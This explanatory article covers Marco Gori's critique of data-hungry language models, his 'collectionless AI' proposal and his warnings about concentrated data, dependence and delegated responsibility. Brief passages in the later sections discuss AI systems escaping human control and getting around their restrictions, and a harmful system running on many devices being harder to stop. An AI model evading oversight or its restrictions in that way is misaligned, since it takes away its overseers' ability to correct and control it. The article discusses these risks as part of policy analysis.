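# Marco Gori's critique of large language models, AI hype and data-hungry AI

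## Who Marco Gori is and how language models learn

Marco Gori is an Italian computer scientist and a professor at the University of Siena. He works on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of internal values. In 2005 he and two colleagues introduced the graph neural network, a design now widely used. He also criticizes how most current AI learns. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar services, are trained on enormous stored collections of text. Gori objects to this dependence partly on scientific grounds, because animals learn without keeping a record of everything they see and hear. His objection is also political, because only a few companies and countries can gather and process data on that scale. He and his Siena colleague Stefano Melacci propose an alternative they call "collectionless AI", in which machines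 learn from experience as it arrives and do not store it.

### Career

Gori studied electronic engineering in Florence and took his doctorate at the University of Bologna in 1990, after doing part of the work at McGill University in Montreal. He has taught computer science at Siena since 1995, according to the University of Siena's *Assegnato al professor Marco Gori il prestigioso “Donald Hebb Award” 2026* (2026). He founded the Siena Artificial Intelligence Lab there and still leads it.

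His best-known work concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, like the atoms of a molecule and the bonds between them. A graph neural network gives every point a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using the lists of neighboring points, until the numbers reflect the point's surroundings as well as the point itself. The network then uses the finished lists to make predictions about single points or the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Gori, Monfardini and Scarselli coined the name in a 2005 conference paper, "A New Model for Learning in Graph Domains". A 2009 journal article gave a fuller analysis and more careful experiments, and it had more than 10,000 citations by 2025, according to the biography accompanying Gori's talk *Collectionless AI and Nature-Inspired Learning*.

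Since the end of 2019, Gori has also worked with 3IA Côte d'Azur, a French AI institute, and he holds one of its chairs at the university in Nice. In a short self-description for another talk, *Collectionless machine learning*, he says his main motive is the idea that cognition arises from natural laws of computation. This belief helps explain why his critique compares machines with animals, when an engineer might only test them on a benchmark.

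In June 2026 the International Neural Network Society gave Gori its Donald Hebb Award at a conference in Maastricht, and the university announced it on July 7. The society reserves the award for neural network research inspired by the brain. Earlier winners include Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented a widely used network with a form of memory. The award's name suits Gori because Hebb's theory describes learning during experience, with no stored examples. Hebb, a Canadian psychologist, proposed in 1949 that the connection between two brain cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to activate the other.

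Gori also has a stake in the argument. Early in 2026 he co-founded UNaIVERSE, where he is scientific director. The company grew out of the university and is building a network of human and AI agents on people's own devices. He still works with the technology he criticizes. His staff page, the University of Siena's *Gori Marco*, lists a 2026 paper on training language models to reason in Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India.

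### How a language model is made

To make an LLM, a developer first gathers web pages, books, articles and computer code, and removes duplicates and junk. The result is a data collection, a stored set of examples that the training program can return to. The program splits the text into tokens, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take someone reading eight hours a day at an ordinary pace roughly 250,000 years to read.

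The network's task is to predict the next token in a stretch of text. Luca Oneto (2023), of the University of Genoa, told an Italian parliamentary committee that the task is to predict the next word of a sentence on the basis of millions of billions of sentences. His description of the task is right, but the number is exaggerated, since 15 trillion tokens make fewer than a trillion sentences.

Suppose the collection contains the sentence "The horses raced around the square", as a report on Siena's Palio might. The network receives the first five words and computes a score for every token it knows. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With invented numbers, one step of training looks like this:

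| Possible next token | Probability before the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|
| track | 0.500 | 0.486 |
| field | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| square | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| all others together | 0.150 | 0.153 |

The token that really comes next is "square", and the network gave it a probability of only 0.10. The training program measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. A perfect prediction would have an error of −ln 1, which is 0. Calculus then yields a number for each score: the token's probability, minus 1 if the token was the right one. For "square" this is 0.10 − 1 = −0.90, for "track" 0.50 and for "field" 0.25. Moving every score in the opposite direction to its number lowers the error, so "square" goes up while "track" and "field" go down. The last column shows a step of one tenth of those amounts. The error falls to about 2.19.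 (The other tokens gain a little because their own scores hardly move while the score of "track" drops.)

A real model computes its scores using billions of weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections inside the network. A procedure called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this on more text, across trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, facts, style and a good deal of reasoning in the process, because all of them help with prediction.

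In *Collectionless Artificial Intelligence*, Gori and Melacci (2023) describe this training as embedding the processed information in the model's parameters, or weights. After training, the model can run on its weights alone, without the original data collection. Gori's criticism of dependence on stored data therefore concerns how people make models and who has the means to make them.

After this process, a network can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good answers, and it learns by the same next-token method. In training from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people chose. A newer method gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, for instance in mathematics or programming, and rewards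 successful attempts. The picture of a machine fed on stored text fits this method less well, since the model learns from its own attempts. But the developers still prepare the problems in advance, and the learning usually still stops before the public uses the model.

### Offline and online learning

The procedure just described is offline learning: training on a stored data collection before the system goes into use. Online learning means updating a system from each piece of data as it arrives. Gori's whole critique turns on this difference, and it has an exact form. Let w stand for the weights and ℓ(w; x) for the error that those weights produce on an example x. An offline learner has N examples in store and seeks weights that make the average error small:

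(1/N) · [ℓ(w; x₁) + ℓ(w; x₂) + … + ℓ(w; x_N)]

It can draw the examples in any order and as often as its developers like. An online learner receives the example x_t at time t, changes its weights,

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · ∇ℓ(w_t; x_t),

and goes on to the next moment without x_t. Here ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way, and η sets the size of the step.

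LLM training also proceeds by small steps of this kind, one batch of text at a time, and developers often run through most of their text only once. But because the text is stored, they can control which text the network is trained on and in what order. They can shuffle it so that a batch mixes chemistry with football and French, return to a passage, discard bad material before training on it, and hold some text back for testing.

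Shuffling the training data matters because a network trained only on racing reports and then only on recipes gets worse at predictions about racing. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the updates for the recipes change the same weights that held what the network had learned about racing. An offline learner avoids most of it by mixing the two subjects. An online learner has to take data in the order it arrives, so it needs some other protection. However, it can adapt to changes that occur after its release, and its developers don't need to own a large dataset.

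Gori and Melacci also point out that in offline learning, the training period is far shorter than the system's working life afterward. The people who label the examples have no direct contact with the machine, because everything passes through the collected data. In Gori and Melacci's own scheme, a person and a learning agent would share an environment, the agent's predictions and actions would feed back into its internal state, and something like "daily assessments" would supplement the usual split between training and testing. Their rules allow at most a small buffer of recent data, whose size stays fixed however long the data stream runs.

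An ordinary chatbot can appear to learn online because the program includes earlier messages in the text from which the model predicts. If a user mentions a nut allergy, the chatbot may later suggest a recipe without nuts, but the model's weights have not changed. Memory features in chat services commonly work in a similar way, by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations. Training a new version on a newer collection of data every few months is also offline learning.

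### The public record

Gori has made his case in books and research papers, before parliament, at seminars and on television. The main statements, in order, are these:

- 2007: *Web Dragons*, a book on search engines by Ian Witten, Gori and Teresa Numerico for readers outside the specialty. Its unease about relying on a few gatekeepers for the web's information returns in the later critique.
- May 10, 2023, Siena: a university conference on ChatGPT in research and teaching. In the programme, the University of Siena's *ChatGPT e modelli di intelligenza artificiale generativa nell'università* (2023), Gori appears in a dialogue on generative AI and medicine and as co-chair, with the rector, of a session on a code of conduct.
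- September 18, 2023: the paper on collectionless AI with Melacci, which addresses other researchers.
- September 19, 2023, Rome: a memorandum for a hearing of the Chamber of Deputies' committee on productive activities, trade and tourism. Gori (2023), in *Indagine conoscitiva sull’intelligenza artificiale*, answers the committee's questions on what AI offers and threatens for Italian industry.
- September 28, 2023, Siena: a debate that the local channel Canale Tre scheduled for broadcast. The poster, the University of Siena's *Umano, disumano, superumano* (2023), has Gori speaking on AI "overtaking" humans and on what then distinguishes the human species.
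- April 5, 2024, Lucca: a seminar at the IMT School, a graduate university. Gori (2024), in *CollectionLess Artificial Intelligence*, repeats the proposal of the 2023 paper and adds that its laws of learning take their inspiration from theoretical physics.
- March 14, 2025, Siena: a meeting on generative AI in teaching, research and play, for which the University of Siena (2025) announced Gori as a speaker.
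- April 23, 2025, Sophia Antipolis, near Nice, and online: an hour-long talk in a seminar series on the digital sciences and their effect on society, which the university announced as the Université Côte d'Azur's *Collectionless AI and Nature-Inspired Learning* (2025). Gori used nearly the same abstract for another talk at IMT Lucca, replacing the project name NARNIAN with its successor, UNaIVERSE.
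- September 2026: a television interview with Roberto Vicaretti on Rainews24, the news channel of Italy's public broadcaster, after warnings from the United States that AI might escape control. The headline of Rainews' *I rischi dell'Intelligenza Artificiale, l'esperto* quotes Gori to the effect that it is enough not to delegate human responsibilities.

Only part of this record is written argument. The 2023 paper sets out the case at length, and the memorandum applies Gori's views to Italian policy. *An Introduction to Cognidynamics* (2024) repeats whole passages of the paper. Two works of the Siena group belong to the turn toward building an alternative. One is *UNaIVERSE* (2025), a technical report by Melacci, Di Maio and colleagues, including Gori. The other is a 2026 book in Italian by Gori, Melacci and Sanarico on decentralizing AI. The evidence for the talks in Lucca and Sophia Antipolis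 consists of abstracts of a paragraph or two. The evidence for the Siena events consists of programmes, a title and an announcement, which show Gori's subject or presence but little about what he argued. The evidence for the Rainews24 interview is a headline and one introductory sentence, too little to show how Gori qualified the remark about responsibility.

The fullest version of Gori's critique, his paper with Melacci, is one of the oldest. They finished it less than ten months after the release of ChatGPT, when LLMs were much weaker than they are now. The later statements that mention more recent systems are mostly short.

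## Gori on the strengths and limits of language models

### What Gori grants

Gori thought highly of language models in 2023 and still does. He and Melacci describe them as a breakthrough for AI as a whole, in the same paper that proposes going in exactly the opposite direction. Gori goes further in the memorandum for parliament, where he describes the architecture of the big web companies' systems, hardware and software together, as the most important cultural advance of our time. He believes future generations will regard it much as we regard the great buildings of past centuries, and he thinks it would be quite wrong to stop this progress. He wants teachers at every level to rework their methods around the "extraordinary potential" of LLMs and expects lifelong education to depend on them too.

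In *An Introduction to Cognidynamics* (2024), Gori quotes Kierkegaard's remark that we understand life backwards but have to live it forwards. He writes that computers can to some extent "live backwards" because they can go back over huge data collections, and he counts this among the reasons for the success of LLMs. He also credits attention, the mechanism a network uses to determine which earlier tokens matter most for the next one, and thinks it was probably a paradigm shift. He admits surprise, since even the inventors of these methods could hardly have predicted where they would lead.

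Gori (2025) was probably praising LLMs when he wrote that they "display embarrassing cognitive qualities". The phrase appears in *The Collectionless AI Universe*, the abstract of a talk in Lucca on May 16, and he had used the same words for his talk near Nice in April. In English, it could mean that the models think embarrassingly badly, but Italian speakers also use *imbarazzante* of a talent so great that it makes other people uncomfortable. The context supports the favorable reading. Gori groups these qualities with the explosion of applications, contrasts both with the bad news that research is running out of fundamental ideas, and then speaks of "spectacular results". He doesn't deny in either abstract that LLMs are intelligent.

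### Faults in the method

Gori makes most of his criticisms of LLMs in the 2023 paper, where he and Melacci cover them in a few paragraphs, without experiments. The best-known fault is hallucination, in which a model produces a fluent but false statement. Gori and Melacci wrote that LLMs were still far from free of it. They gave no cause, but next-token training may be one, because it favors likely continuations, and an invented court case can look as likely as a real one.

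A language model also picks up the prejudices in its data, and Gori and Melacci argue that this problem gets more serious as the data collection grows. Many developers build on somebody else's pretrained model and inherit its biases. These points are true, but they are a weak argument for learning from live experience, because an agent that learns from the people around it picks up their prejudices too, and nobody can clean the data beforehand. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day in March 2016 because users had got it to post racist abuse.

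Much the same is true of Gori and Melacci's complaint that developers can't guarantee how a finished model will behave. Choosing the data gives developers some idea of what a model could learn, but less idea of what it will do. Gori and Melacci expect an agent to become more controllable through gradual interaction with a person. It may, as an apprentice does when working beside someone. But an agent that keeps learning may soon behave differently from the version its developers tested, whereas a model with fixed weights stays the same.

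Gori and Melacci make the more specific criticism that labelers have no contact with the machine. Someone in an office labels a photograph "cup" and moves on to the next. A person in the same room as a robot could correct it as it reached for a hot cup, and the robot could ask about an unfamiliar object. They argue that such labels would suit the situation better. This criticism applies to only part of LLM training. Next-token prediction needs no labelers because the text itself contains the right answer. Outside judges are used only in training from human preferences. When a model learns by solving programming problems, a failed attempt can also produce an error message for it to use.

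Gori's most original complaint is that offline learning ignores the order of events. Suppose a camera films a ball rolling across a table and knocking over a glass of water. Suppose we then cut the film into five frames, shuffle them in with millions of others, and train a network on them one at a time. The network can learn that balls, glasses and puddles often appear on the same table, but it can't learn from these frames that the ball came first. This is because the formula for offline learning adds up the errors on separate examples, and a sum is the same in any order. The five frames have 120 possible orders, and the total error is identical for all of them, including the reverse of what happened.

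Gori and Melacci conclude that networks trained like this on perceptual tasks can capture only part of the causal structure of what they predict. They also cite their book with Alessandro Betti for the claim that leaving out time makes the learning problem much harder to solve computationally.

This criticism applies more to image classifiers than to LLMs. Developers shuffle passages of text, but the words inside each passage stay in order, so a model trained on a description of the accident still processes the ball before the puddle. Training on whole video clips also preserves order. But order alone doesn't establish causation, since a falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it. To find that out, an agent has to intervene, for instance by holding the needle still and seeing whether the storm arrives anyway. The stronger half of Gori and Melacci's argument is that the agents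 they want would at least be able to act.

In 2024 Gori added an objection from physics. In the mathematics of a standard deep network, a signal crosses every layer instantly, which could not happen in a brain. An engineer can ignore this, but it is a serious defect for someone looking for natural laws of computation.

### Judging agents by watching them

Gori also doubts the usual way of measuring AI, which is to compare systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring. Gori and Melacci liken these to the intelligence tests of the French psychologist Alfred Binet, in that a profession agrees on a standard test and then defines ability by it. People normally judge one another without such tests. They can notice that someone sees badly after a short time together, without needing many labeled examples.

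Gori and Melacci would like researchers to work *en plein air*, like the Impressionists who painted outdoors. Laboratories would open their doors, at least virtually, so that members of the public could watch an agent at work, set it tasks under conditions they chose, and come back later to see whether it had improved or got worse. Gori and Melacci take the chat services as evidence that this can work, because a free and simple interface let anyone ask questions and judge the replies. They add that organizers would have to keep out spam.

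Since 2023 the website Chatbot Arena has done something close to this, showing visitors two anonymous answers to their own question and asking which is better. Visitors tend to favor long and well-formatted answers, and few of them could tell a sound proof from a merely plausible one. Gori's scheme would have the same weakness, because people are best at judging skills they share. Still, a later report from the evaluation organization METR supports the suspicion of fixed tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

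### Saturation and the "AI winter"

For the 2025 talks, Gori wrote that applications are multiplying while research seems to be heading toward "saturation of the fundamental ideas" behind the large companies' results. He asked whether an "AI winter" was creeping into research. The term refers to periods in the 1970s and late 1980s when disappointed governments and firms cut their spending on AI. Unlike those periods, the winter Gori asked about would be limited to research and would come while money and customers are plentiful.

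Gori may have meant that the models were about to stop improving, or that they keep improving with the same few ideas while nobody finds a new one. A field can run short of new ideas for decades and still make better products, as car makers did with the piston engine.

On capability there is now a good record. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the error of the company's base models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own computer code. A base model is the network as it stands after next-token training, before any later stage. The measure is the error from the racing example, averaged over all tokens. Several of the values appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Turned back into probabilities, they are easier to picture:

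| Model | Average error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to this record for METR. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

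When Gori spoke in spring 2025, there was some reason to suspect that plain next-token training was yielding less, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 with a base model that was hardly better. But the finished models were still improving quickly, because developers rewarded them for correct answers and let them reason at length before replying. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of four measures sped up when these reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

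The break in 2026 is less certain than the ratio of 7.1 suggests. OpenAI used a small test set, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the flat years would look flatter than they were. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the acceleration ranges from four to ten times depending on the fit, and two broad indices of capability show no matching break. In the same report, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gives a likely reason for the mismatch, which is that large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable but barely changed their prediction error. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*,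 found something similar in models that anyone can download. With the base model's error held fixed, their capability still rose about half as fast as that of the best such models.

These corrections concern the source of the progress, and they rule out a stall. METR's study of Anthropic, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that the company has recently progressed about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

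A result from October 2026 indicates how capable the models have become. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but most computer scientists accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that one of its models found, without human input, the core of a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which rules out any fixed c.

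Whether AI research is short of ideas is harder to settle, but recent gains in efficiency are evidence that it isn't. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability each year with about a sixth of the computation they needed the year before. Faster chips and bigger budgets can't explain that. Magic, a small company, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its team had matched a leading downloadable base model with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for around half a million dollars.

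They are improvements to one recipe, though. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining "is not plateauing, but it's boring", and he expects some of the gains to come from choices such as how much code to include in the training data. Pachocki himself holds that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the results of one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Gori would probably agree. Some of the industry's researchers are dissatisfied with this approach. Palazzolo, in *Why Some Researchers at OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon Want to Change*, reports interest in reworking the stages of training and in models that keep learning.

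The best support for Gori comes from tests of open-ended work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Yet in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI a transformative technology, though they expect slow human and organizational change to hold back its effects. Part of the reason for the models' weakness is that reinforcement learning needs a verdict on each attempt. A proof checker can give one in seconds, but it may take years to judge a new research direction, which is the kind of work Gori finds lacking.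 Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If he is right, Gori's claim will look much weaker.

For now, the claim holds up only as the narrower observation that progress since 2025 still depends on training predictors on huge stored collections of data, and that no other way of learning has produced comparable results. It fails if it means that models had stopped improving or soon would, though Gori's wording doesn't commit him to that. It also fails if it means that the ideas behind LLMs could yield little further progress in 2025.

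## The risks Gori puts first: concentrated data, dependence and delegated responsibility

Gori's political objection to current AI applies even if the models are capable, because the more useful they become, the more people depend on the few companies that make them. In his memorandum for parliament, Gori says the main problem of the whole field is that large data collections are concentrated in a few private companies.

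### From search engines to language models

The argument begins with search engines. A search company can't look through the whole Web for every query, so it copies the pages beforehand and builds an index. Like the index of a book, it lists the pages where each word appears. A good search engine therefore needs an enormous central store of data. Gori and Melacci call this data a "new black gold" and write that the search companies saw its value early. The public got in return free services that hardly anyone had imagined a few years before, and soon came to rely on them almost completely.

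*Web Dragons* (Witten, Gori and Numerico, 2007) compared search engines to dragons, which are typically powerful, wise and helpful in East Asian tradition but usually bring death and disorder in European stories. Both descriptions suited search engines, which helped people every day but were also independent and unpredictable. The book also compared them to librarians, the gatekeepers of information in earlier centuries. It ends with some possible futures, including the rise of peer-to-peer networks, as Computerworld noted in a review. In these networks, computers exchange data directly without a central server, and Gori is now building one.

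In the memorandum, Gori extends the argument to LLMs. He writes that the web companies' business model had already upset other markets, and that generative AI strengthened their dominance because they had privileged access to large data collections. He calls the problem insidious because the companies' free services are excellent. He thinks the dragon image still fits and may matter even more now.

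The history doesn't entirely support this step. OpenAI, which set off the boom, had no search engine. About 60% of the text it used to train GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. Google had a vast search index and had invented the type of network that GPT-3 used, yet it released its chatbot, Bard, months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's advantages included a lot of money and the use of Microsoft's data centers. Exclusive data may matter more now, since many publishers block crawlers or charge for their archives, and the chat companies hold millions of conversations that nobody else has.

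In September 2025, Gori drew a useful distinction between search engines and intelligent agents when he opened a conference in Siena for librarians and other users of library software. In *UNaIVERSE in the World of Libraries*, Gori (2025) accepts that search engines grew out of accumulated data but argues that intelligent agents don't need it. If he is right, a library could run agents with particular skills on its own machines, protect its readers' privacy from the start, and link its agents to those of other libraries. Libraries are well placed to try this because they already have their own catalogs and collections. Elsewhere the distinction is less clear, since many chatbots now search the Web before they answer. However an agent learned language, it needs access to a search index to answer a question about this morning's train strike.

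### The memorandum of September 2023

The parliamentary inquiry held its hearings between September 19, 2023 and February 21, 2024, and in its final document the Camera dei deputati, the lower house, lists Gori among the experts who testified. His memorandum takes up an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which in March 2023 had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks disagreed about the dangers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning of grave risks, while Yann LeCun expected AI to bring a kind of renaissance. (Gori's word is "Risorgimento", which is also the Italian name for the unification of the country.)

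Gori had recently discussed the letter with LeCun and Bengio. He writes that he fully shares LeCun's position and is equally convinced that the world faces the serious risks Hinton and Bengio describe.

LeCun thought that fears of an AI takeover were misplaced, whereas Hinton and Bengio took the loss of human control seriously. These views are hard to reconcile as they stand, and Gori responds by giving the danger a different source. He and Melacci connect the whole debate about rogue AI with ever larger data collections, which only very rich organizations can afford to exploit. This helps explain why power becomes concentrated in a few organizations. It doesn't do much to address loss of control, because a system with a harmful goal would be dangerous whether it had learned from an archive or from live experience. Such a system might even be harder to stop if it ran on a million private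 devices, since a government can inspect three companies far more easily. Gori's remedy would do more to prevent a company or state that controls AI from abusing it.

Most of the risks in the memorandum come from dependence. Gori thinks that building an Italian school system's teaching around an American chatbot would, in the long run, create a dangerous reliance on tools that other governments might control. He also thinks some countries could lose part or all of their access to LLMs. An Italian firm that has built its product on ChatGPT could also lose that product if someone deliberately cut off the service. He concludes that Italy, or at least Europe, needs autonomy in AI.

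He also expects AI to widen the gap between the world's rich and poor, but he describes no mechanism and leaves the matter to politics.

Gori admits that his comparison to nuclear weapons looks untenable at first sight. He applies it mainly to the remedy, saying that reducing concentrations of data would have something in common with reducing the processes that lead to nuclear arms. He reasons that dominance in AI, including military AI, shifts power between states, and adds that the risks of AI are subtler and harder to grasp. But data is poorly suited to arms control, because anyone who holds a collection can copy it and keep the copy in an ordinary office, while inspectors can count missiles and visit enrichment plants. Large data centers would be easier to control, because they are expensive, conspicuous and dependent on a few chip suppliers.

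### Less data and fewer laws

Gori doubts that governments could enforce a slowdown of AI. He proposes that they limit the accumulation of data instead, with Europe taking the lead. He objects to the constant gathering of perceptual data, such as pictures, video and sound, particularly from social networks. Scientific data collection would continue, above all in biology and medicine. In the 2023 paper, Gori and Melacci similarly point out that if a phone sends what its camera and microphone pick up to a remote computer, the way that computer stores the data becomes a privacy problem.

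At the same time, Gori wants less legislation. He complains that Europe is always chasing, in a "defensive" spirit, technologies that others have established, and that it holds back new ventures by giving too much weight to ethical and especially legal questions. He would concentrate on a few matters. Lawmakers should regulate access to personal data while leaving people reasonable room to use the services that need it. Europe should gradually use less technology from other continents. Every project should follow privacy by design, which means building systems to protect personal data from the start.

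Part of this was already law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires data protection by design and limits organizations to collecting the personal data they need. It didn't prevent the concentration that Gori describes. Strict enforcement can also interrupt access to AI services. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Italians had therefore already lost access once, because of their own regulator, when Gori warned that foreign governments might cut it off.

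A limit on accumulating data could also protect the companies it was meant to weaken. They would keep the data they already had, while newcomers would find it harder to catch up. The memorandum contains no proposal for data already collected.

Gori thinks the present order may not be stable and that serious alternatives could arise in Europe. His reason is that several web companies were each worth about as much as all the real estate in Italy, excluding artistic and luxury buildings, though most had appeared on the market only around the beginning of the century. He wants long-term funding for AI research in Italy, which he says has at least a thousand researchers in the field. He would also give academics credit toward promotion for working with small firms, which find it hard to spare people and money for AI.

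### Who remains responsible

Gori expects AI to replace or supplement much office work, and he considers low-level office jobs certainly at risk. He expects the standard for the remaining jobs to rise. In the memorandum he describes a professional who can work productively with an intelligent agent, then makes a personal decision and takes responsibility for it. Three years later, Rainews used a similar idea in the headline of its interview with him: it is enough not to delegate human responsibilities.

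This rule is sensible for a doctor who reads an AI's suggestion and then signs the prescription, but Gori's own plans for the economy would make it hard to follow. He proposes freezing hiring for bureaucratic work in both private firms and public offices, with AI gradually taking over from the staff. The savings could go to small businesses and to the care of children and the elderly. If an AI drafted 500 permit decisions a day and the one remaining official signed them all, that official would be formally responsible for each decision but would have less than a minute to review it.

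The rule in the headline also only partly addresses the warnings that prompted the interview, which were about AI escaping control. People can decide what to delegate to a system, but a system that gets around its restrictions is doing things nobody delegated to it.

### The American order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to leading AI models, much as Gori had feared. The Commerce Department, citing national security, told the American company Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

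The US order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains, but it didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, so Americans lost access too. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that the company called the measure disproportionate.

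Access came back in stages. On June 26, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Both Anthropic models were generally available again on July 1.

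The episode supports the central part of Gori's warning. A European firm could lose a model it relied on overnight, even if its country had no dispute with the United States. Gori had written of targeted withdrawals and of particular countries losing access, whereas the order applied equally to an Italian in Siena and a Canadian in Texas. It also affected only two models, for less than three weeks.

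Some of the uncertainty has lasted longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use their AI. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, and that outsiders could not tell whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

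But the order supports Gori's fear more than his remedy. Mythos 5 is a cybersecurity model, and the government was presumably worried about the model's capabilities. A model with the same capabilities would have raised the same worry even if it had learned without stored data.

Having the model on their own machine protects users from such an order. A firm in Siena that had downloaded the weights of an openly released model could have kept using it in June. LeCun has long argued for open release as a way to keep AI out of the control of a few companies. Open release gives users much of the independence Gori wants without a new kind of machine learning, though they still depend on someone else for the next version.

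### Data and computing power

In the memorandum, Gori attributes the concentration of power to data, but in his talk to the librarians he attributes the rise of LLMs to accumulated data "combined with extraordinary computing resources". The second account is better, and it makes his policy look incomplete. If computing power is scarcer than data, a limit on data will leave much of the concentration in place.

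Computing power seems to be a tighter limit than data. Anyone can download Common Crawl for free, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed, which gives Gori some encouragement, because a good idea can spread to a smaller company or another country much more easily than a data center can.

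A country can evidently have plenty of data and still lack what it needs to train large models. China has more than a billion internet users, with their own search engines and social networks. But in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers have struggled to replace them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

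A European limit on data also wouldn't take chips away from the companies that own them. Those companies could train models on public text, archives they pay for, or mathematics and programming problems. Gori's limits would matter most for data that is private and hard to replace, such as a social network's videos. Medical records are another example, but he would let scientists keep collecting them.

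### Moving the computing to people's devices

Gori's answer to this objection is to disperse the computing as well. He and Melacci want agents to learn on edge devices, such as phones and personal computers, instead of sending data to a data center. They expect this to reduce the power of both companies and governments. Their "trump card" is the number of devices. If enough devices learn continuously from their surroundings, together they will process more information than any company could collect and store.

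The world's phones have enough raw computing power to train a very large model, which takes roughly 10²⁶ operations. If a phone can manage 10¹² useful operations a second, one phone would need 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. A billion phones would need 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day.

But they would have to work on the same model, which is much harder. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, far more than a phone's working memory can hold. Sending them once over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes 18 hours, and in ordinary training the machines combine their updates hundreds of thousands of times.

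Gori and Melacci avoid the problem by giving up the single large model. Each of their agents would learn from its own surroundings and exchange short messages with the others, tailored to the recipient. They think this might also save energy, but admit a reliable comparison is hardly possible because the consumption would move from a few big centers to many small machines.

The devices also depend on the big companies. Apple and Google control the operating systems of nearly all phones outside China, and either could limit what an agent may do on its system. A personal computer with open software would leave its owner more independent, but fewer people have one with them all day.

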